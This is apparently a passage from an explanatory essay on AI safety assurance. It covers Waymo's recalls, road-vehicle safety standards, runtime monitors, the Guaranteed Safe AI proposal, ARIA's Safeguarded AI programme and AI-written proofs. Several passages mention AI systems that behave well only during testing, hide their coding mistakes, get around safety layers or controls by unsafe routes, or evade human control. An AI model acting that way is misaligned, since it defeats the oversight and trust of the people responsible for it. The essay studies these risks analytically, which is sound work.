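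A second recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car stopped for an officer, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. The car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6.

The freeway failures do not contradict the 82% reduction, because that figure does not cover freeway driving. Even a comparison that included freeways would not have counted the 11 entries, since none caused a collision or an injury. The lack of collisions is only weak evidence that the entries were safe. If each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 11 did.

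The failures also show why the operator cannot assume a fix has worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) describes a similar case. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses, but most of the violations that federal investigators are now examining happened after the update.

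### Safety cases and road-vehicle standards

Waymo doesn't use its crash record to decide whether a new release is safe enough. For that it relies on a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument breaks one broad claim down into narrower ones that tests or analysis can support. A simplified version for closed freeway lanes might claim that the risk of hitting a road worker is acceptably low because:

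- The car recognises closed lanes in time to stay out of them. The evidence could be tests on real and simulated closures.
- If it enters one anyway, it slows down and leaves. The evidence could be tests that start inside a closed lane.
- The tested closures are representative of real ones. The evidence could be a survey of road works and a record of surprises in operation.

The November incidents contradict the first claim. They also cast doubt on the second because, according to the recall filing, a car may keep driving at high speed after it enters a closed lane.

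Several standards guide such arguments, but none requires proof that a car's networks are correct. ISO 26262, the established standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without one, from limited performance or an incomplete specification, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explain in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*.

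ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers change the design to deal with known hazards and test widely to discover unknown ones. They stop when they can argue that the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after these measures, is not unreasonable. Waymo knew about the danger of construction zones by May at the latest, so the difficulty in November was showing that the fix worked.

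UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle but doesn't set a maximum crash rate. Developers must define measurements that would reveal when a claim in the safety case is false, and keep taking them while the vehicles are in use. For example, developers could count entries into closed lanes per million freeway miles, which can expose a problem before anyone gets hurt.

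ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive requirements for a network from those for the vehicle, check whether the training and test data suit the intended conditions, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. Păsăreanu and colleagues also worked back from the system to the network, but they could calculate exactly which errors were dangerous because their taxiing aircraft had only a few possible states.

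All of these standards leave a lot to judgement. Someone has to decide how much risk is reasonable, and a safety case can look complete even if its writers have overlooked a hazard. Bensalem and colleagues complain that existing standards and guidelines offer only high-level principles and leave the concrete methods open to interpretation.

### Combining guarantees for the system and its parts

Bensalem and colleagues want to replace some of this judgement with statistical guarantees. They consider absolute guarantees infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. Their goal is a statement of the form

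P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

which means that the error rate is at most ε, with confidence of more than 1 − δ. They propose to reach it in two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system, partly in simulation, to find out how its parts interact. They then analyse each AI component on its own and work out how its guarantee carries over to the system.

The second step pairs the network with a runtime monitor. Developers record the network's internal values on inputs with known answers, group similar values together and draw a box around each group. The monitor accepts a new decision if its values fall in a box of correct decisions and rejects it if they fall in a box of wrong ones. This approach then requires statistical bounds on how often a box's verdict is wrong and how often the monitor is wrong about whether an input belongs in one of the confirmed boxes.

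By the zero-failure rule, if 1,000 new inputs fall in a box and the network is right on all of them, its error rate in that box is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. With 100 such boxes, though, about five of the limits could be wrong. To have 95% confidence in all 100 limits together, each limit needs 99.95% confidence, which raises it to 0.76%. Bensalem and colleagues leave the formula for combining their two bounds to future work.

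Butler and Finelli's argument about redundant programs raises a more serious objection to inferring the safety of a whole car from guarantees for its components. Suppose one network uses cameras and another uses lasers, and each is guaranteed to miss at most one obstacle in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle at most once in 100 million. If the same unusual obstacles confuse both, they could miss as many as one in 10,000 together. The guarantees are compatible with either figure. Showing by testing that joint errors are as rare as one in 100 million would take about 300 million encounters with obstacles, so the component guarantees would not have reduced the testing needed.

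Bensalem and colleagues partly anticipate this. When errors may be correlated, they recommend a guarantee about the current input instead of an average over all inputs. But they would base that guarantee on local robustness, and two networks could both be stable around the same mistake.

Their guarantees also assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Boxes built from city driving would give no valid error rate for a coned-off freeway lane. At best, the lane would fall outside every box and the monitor would raise an alarm, but the car would still need a safe way to respond at freeway speed.

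## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and the dispute over where safety lies

A driving record is good evidence only while future driving resembles past driving. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) expect that the future behavior of very capable AI systems won't reliably resemble their past behavior, because these systems will create new situations and might behave well only during testing. They want developers to prove what an AI system's actions would do to the world. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

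Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI, or one particular output, meets the specification in the world model. It may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Most of the specifications for aircraft and image networks restricted the network's outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues want to restrict outcomes, such as injuries, so they need a world model to connect outputs to outcomes.

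### Checking a plan instead of a network

Suppose an AI plans how much water to release from a reservoir each hour. The reservoir holds 60 units, and the specification requires the level to stay between 20 and 100. In the world model, between 0 and 10 units flow in every hour and the planned release flows out. The verifier can work out the possible levels with interval arithmetic:

| Hour | Release in plan A | Possible level | Release in plan B | Possible level |
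|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| 1 | 5 | 55–65 | 20 | 40–50 |
| 2 | 15 | 40–60 | 20 | 20–40 |
| 3 | 10 | 30–60 | 10 | 10–40 |

The verifier approves plan A and rejects plan B, under which the level could fall to 10. The check takes a few additions, no matter how large the network that wrote the plan is. The proposal leaves the network unverified and requires the verifier to approve each output before it takes effect.

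Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model will probably be easier to understand than a network, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. But this helps only where people know the rules, as they do for water in a reservoir.

A plan can still go wrong even when the verifier has correctly approved it. If the world model is wrong and a storm brings 50 units in the first hour, plan A lets the level rise to 105. Releasing 15 units in an hour might flood a village downstream that the specification doesn't mention.

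To guard against errors in the world model, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a runtime monitor and a trusted backup controller, much as in Sha's Simplex architecture. A monitor that measured an inflow of more than 10 units would switch control to the backup. They also suggest approving the AI for a limited time and checking it again before it continues, which leaves less time for the world model to go wrong.

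### Levels of assurance

The proposal covers a whole range of methods. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest levels | Middle levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Learned models of cause and effect, which people test or fully audit | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world |
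| Specification (0–7) | None, the intuition of human judges, or ordinary language that an AI interprets | Hand-written rules for limited properties, or formal rules that use neural networks for some concepts | Hand-written rules for broad properties, or a complete account of what people want |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or a set of tests | Automated attacks, or searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | Searches with known coverage after a finite time, or a proved limit on the probability of failure |

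"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level in one part doesn't make up for a low level in another. Sydney Katz and colleagues, for example, had a sound verifier and an exact specification for their taxiing aircraft, but their camera images came from a trained generator, which is only level 1 as a world model.

The specification is the hardest part for a general-purpose chatbot. Whether advice causes harm can depend on almost any fact about the person who receives it, so a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule against advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read a large network's beliefs.

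### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to carry out these ideas is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. It runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

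The programme had three strands: mathematical tools, an £18 million machine learning project and practical applications. In April 2025, nine teams began work on applications, with energy networks and clinical trials among the intended uses. Two of the teams were led from Oxford, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes their task as developing quantitative safety guarantees.

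In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the machine learning project shortly before applications closed, and its money went to the mathematical tools. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that ordinary models would therefore soon have many of the skills the project was meant to develop.

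ARIA then dropped the second phase of the applications strand and turned to cybersecurity. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI than an open-ended chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, but rapid progress had since ruled out that possibility. Nora Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

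Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. The teams work in eight-week sprints, using AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team attacks each verified system. ARIA requires the proofs to include their threat models and assumptions.

ARIA had not announced a finished demonstration by December 2026. One of the earlier application teams, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. In late 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The best precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme that didn't involve AI. Between 2012 and 2017 it built verified flight-control software for aircraft including a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break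 the software.

In the new direction, the guarantee covers what an AI produces rather than the AI itself. A proof that a firewall blocks every forbidden connection is useful no matter which AI wrote the firewall, but it doesn't limit what that AI does elsewhere.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson doubts that proofs of this kind will ever apply to the physical world in time to matter. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), he points out that a proof is about symbols and engineers have no formal guarantees about the physical behaviour of any deployed machine. In one of his examples, engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have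 failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Researchers would also need detailed measurements of the body before starting the simulation.

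One commenter objects that nobody needs to attempt the task Dickson criticises. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the much narrower goal of DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof that doesn't simulate a body could show that a machine never makes anything on a list of forbidden sequences, but this would not stop someone from making a new pathogen. Dickson's objection is sound against a more ambitious system that Dalrymple and colleagues also describe, which would use a model of how molecules cause disease to limit the risk from any sequence.

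In the discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied to Dickson that physicists already have complete equations for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a molecule's toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

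Another commenter showed that the difficulty extends beyond physics. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that is a fact about the program. To prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, the programmer would need a specification describing every way in which harmless-looking requests could damage any other system on the internet. Nobody can write that specification, even though the program's surroundings are also software with exact behaviour.

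Omohundro's own aim is closer to ARIA's current one. He wants to prove that infrastructure, including the hardware that AI runs on, can withstand attacks by AI. When asked about a hostile AI that built its own infrastructure in a hidden place, he agreed that this could be a huge problem.

### The proponents' replies

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they make three replies.

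They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Human behaviour, for example, can enter it as a range of possible actions, like the inflow to the reservoir. They also give a formula for errors in the model itself. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that has been proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If a world model has an independent 0.1% chance of error (ε) at each step, and a plan takes one step per second, the chance that every prediction is correct for an hour is less than 3%. Raising that chance to 99% for a plan of n steps requires an ε of about 0.01/n. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence requires a test about 300 times as long as the plan, with no wrong predictions. That is 12.5 days for a one-hour plan, which is practical, but 300 years of combined operation for a one-year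 plan. Confidence in the world model therefore still comes from statistics, even if the proof about the plan is exact.

They next reply that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This is a good argument against the claim that such models are impossible in principle. It doesn't show that people could read or audit one, since the AI's knowledge might be spread across billions of weights. The AI also needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to allow for everything that could go wrong.

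Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This concedes much of Dickson's point, since the guarantee is relative to its assumptions. But Dickson is wrong to treat the proposal as mainly a promise of zero failures, because the proposal's definition includes limits on the probability of harm. He accepts that engineers can usefully estimate how likely a bridge is to fail. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridges, noting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. That theory made bridges far safer without proving that any particular bridge would stand.

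### Provably safe driverless cars

Driverless cars are one of Dickson's main test cases. Developers have invested heavily in them and lives depend on them, yet no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. He argues that if developers can't prove that a car is safe, they are unlikely to prove safety against more complex threats.

Dalrymple and colleagues outline what a provably safe car would involve. Its specification would be a rulebook for driving, and its world model would cover other road users, the weather and the rest of the car. Monitors would check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still held. If they didn't, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of safety rules that required weaker assumptions.

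The braking rule from the discussion of aircraft collisions shows the limits of such a proof. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, it required a gap of at least 90 metres. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, the car would need 450 metres. A car that kept only the 90-metre gap would crash, even though the theorem would still be correct. A monitor could prevent this by switching to a more cautious rule, as long as it detected the ice before the car needed to brake.

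It is therefore reasonable to call a system "provably safe" only if the assumptions are stated too. Stating them is also useful because a regulator can then ask how often roads are icy and what the monitor does when they are. But a longer list of assumptions doesn't show what is missing from the rulebook. The braking rule, for example, would not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes.

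### What AI-written proofs change

Omohundro also wrote in 2024 that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which he thought would make verified systems possible. The theorem-proving forecast has held up well. AI theorem proving matters most for ordinary software, where the world model can be small and the specification exact.

The usual example of how much work such proofs used to take is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. It has about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof that this code behaves as an abstract description of the kernel requires is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of code. The original proof took about 20 person-years.

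Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a language model, AutoReal-Prover, to write parts of the seL4 proof. The model has 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on an organisation's own computers. For each theorem, it received the statement along with relevant definitions and earlier results, and wrote a complete proof, which the proof checker Isabelle accepted or rejected. AutoReal-Prover proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%), none of which had appeared in its training data. GPT-4 had achieved the best earlier result on seL4, 27.06%, on a different set of 340 theorems. On three projects about cryptography, AutoReal-Prover proved 243 of 451 theorems.

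Wrong attempts do little damage because Isabelle rejects them, which is a real advantage over trusting a verifier's unsupported verdict. But the 660 theorems already existed. People had decided what the kernel should do, divided the proof into manageable statements and supplied many of the intermediate results. The success rate therefore measures how often the model could fill in a missing proof, and doesn't show how much of a new kernel it could verify from scratch.

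Other systems start from a specification and write both the program and its proof. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann reports on a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 such specifications. General-purpose models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. She also describes a team that used general-purpose AI in 2026 to rewrite zlib, a compression library found on almost every computer, in the proof language Lean. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

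This theorem about real software is useful, but it also shows how much depends on the specification. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the same property without compressing anything. The property also doesn't cover damaged or malicious files that the compressor never produced, which attackers often use. Developers can close these gaps by proving further properties, but someone has to think of them. Ammann likewise writes that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions.

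AI can also help to write specifications, but a proof checker cannot check whether a specification expresses what its author meant. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as running programs or making payments. On one benchmark, language models translated English descriptions into a formal language for planning problems, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. If nobody caught the errors, a perfect prover would prove the wrong thing about two times in three. Newer models may well translate better, and people can look for mistakes by asking the AI for examples that two candidate specifications treat differently.

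World models have the same weakness. An AI might write the equations for a power grid in an afternoon and prove that a controller keeps them stable, but checking whether the real grid follows those equations requires measurements. The hardware running a verified program is also part of the world, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

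If proofs become easy to produce, a careless specification might become more dangerous, because an AI that searches hard for a program satisfying the formal rules is more likely to find one that satisfies the rules but not their intent. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore warn that a specification must be very accurate when a powerful system is optimising against it. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort auditing specifications as AI takes over the search for proofs.

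Some researchers hope to apply this new proving ability to neural networks. The talk *Provably Safe AI*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an automated method that extracts the algorithm inside a small network and rewites it as a Python program. In the talk's example, a network learned to add numbers, and the researchers proved that the extracted program adds all numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. As with the compact proofs for small transformers, this works because the task has an exact specification. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another FAR.AI talk, supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI. One of its objections is that verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI.

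### Whether safety is a property of the model

Most people use general-purpose models without a gatekeeper or a world model. Developers try to make the models themselves safe by training them to refuse harmful requests and searching for prompts that get past the training. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this effort wrongly assumes safety is a property of the model. They compare it to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things, a comparison that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes.

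Their reason is that harm depends on context, which is often missing from the model's input. Suppose a payroll clerk and a thief use identical prompts to request an email telling staff to confirm their bank details on a linked page. A model that receives only the prompt must treat both alike, so it either refuses the clerk or helps the thief. Neither more training nor a proof about the model can solve this, because the information that separates the two cases isn't in the input. An email provider, however, can see that the link leads to a newly registered site and that the message went to 10,000 strangers.

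This argument is very strong for requests that are usually innocent, but weaker for requests that hardly anyone has a good reason to make. For example, a model that refuses to give working instructions for a nerve agent will inconvenience a few chemists, which most people would accept. The argument also applies mainly to misuse, where a person wants to cause harm, and doesn't cover harmful actions a model takes that nobody asked for.

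In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Jeffrey Snover defends the system-level view from an engineer's perspective. He imagines a system that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However intelligent the model inside is, the system can only give one of those two answers. This is the simplest form of the gatekeeper idea, and it works because the outputs are so limited. An agent that writes and runs its own code has far more ways to do harm, and restricting it to two outputs would make it useless.

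### Why the model still matters

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He agrees that many protections belong in the system or its surroundings, but thinks some work best in the model and that a blanket rule against either approach is unhelpful.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the model without the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. A purely system-level approach then depends on whoever runs the copy, who may be the person it is meant to stop. ARIA's change of plan is an example, since a gatekeeper offers little protection when people can get comparable models without one. Training a model to refuse requests doesn't fully solve the problem either, because someone with the weights can remove the refusals with further training. For released weights, the model's capabilities matter most, and the developer's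 main chance to act is before release.

A model also carries its dispositions into every system that uses it. If a model sometimes hides its mistakes when it writes code, a thousand companies that build on it may all have the same problem, and each may see too few cases to notice. Because these failures would be correlated, using one copy of the model to check another would help less than it seems to.

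Dantas and colleagues describe evidence that system-level controls alone can compensate poorly for bad dispositions. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a safety layer blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review rates the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from a single study. The finding is consistent with the aircraft collisions, which showed the weakness of checking decisions one at a time.

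Most uses of a general-purpose model don't yet exist when its developer decides whether to release it. A regulator who wants to intervene at that stage can examine only the model, its test results and the developer's plans. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to carry the burden of showing safety once a model passes certain thresholds of risk or capability, but regulators would have to assess the model itself to know whether it had passed them.

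### What to evaluate

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) names the two kinds of assessment. *Downstream* safety, which engineers traditionally assess, is the safety of a system in its context of use, such as a driverless car on roads with a known layout and speed limits. *Upstream* safety concerns features of a model that matter beyond any one application, such as its ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

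Suppose an upstream evaluation finds that a model can write working attacks on common software. What the finding means depends on how people will use the model:

| Use of the model | Main protection | What to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier with two possible answers | The system ignores every other output | How often it is wrong, and what an error leads to |
| A coding agent on a company's servers | Permissions, monitors and staff | The agent with its real permissions, including attempts to get around the controls |
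| Weights that anyone can download | Nothing the developer controls | What the model can do after someone has removed its refusals |

For the coding agent, the company would also want to know whether the model tends to look for ways around its controls. An upstream evaluation can test for this across many simulated environments, which few companies could afford to build themselves. The company still has to test its own permissions and monitors, because the model's developer knows nothing about them.

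Upstream results alone can be enough to withhold a model's weights, since everyone who downloads them will have access to a dangerous ability. To approve the coding agent, the company needs a safety case for the agent on its own servers, with the upstream results as only part of the evidence.
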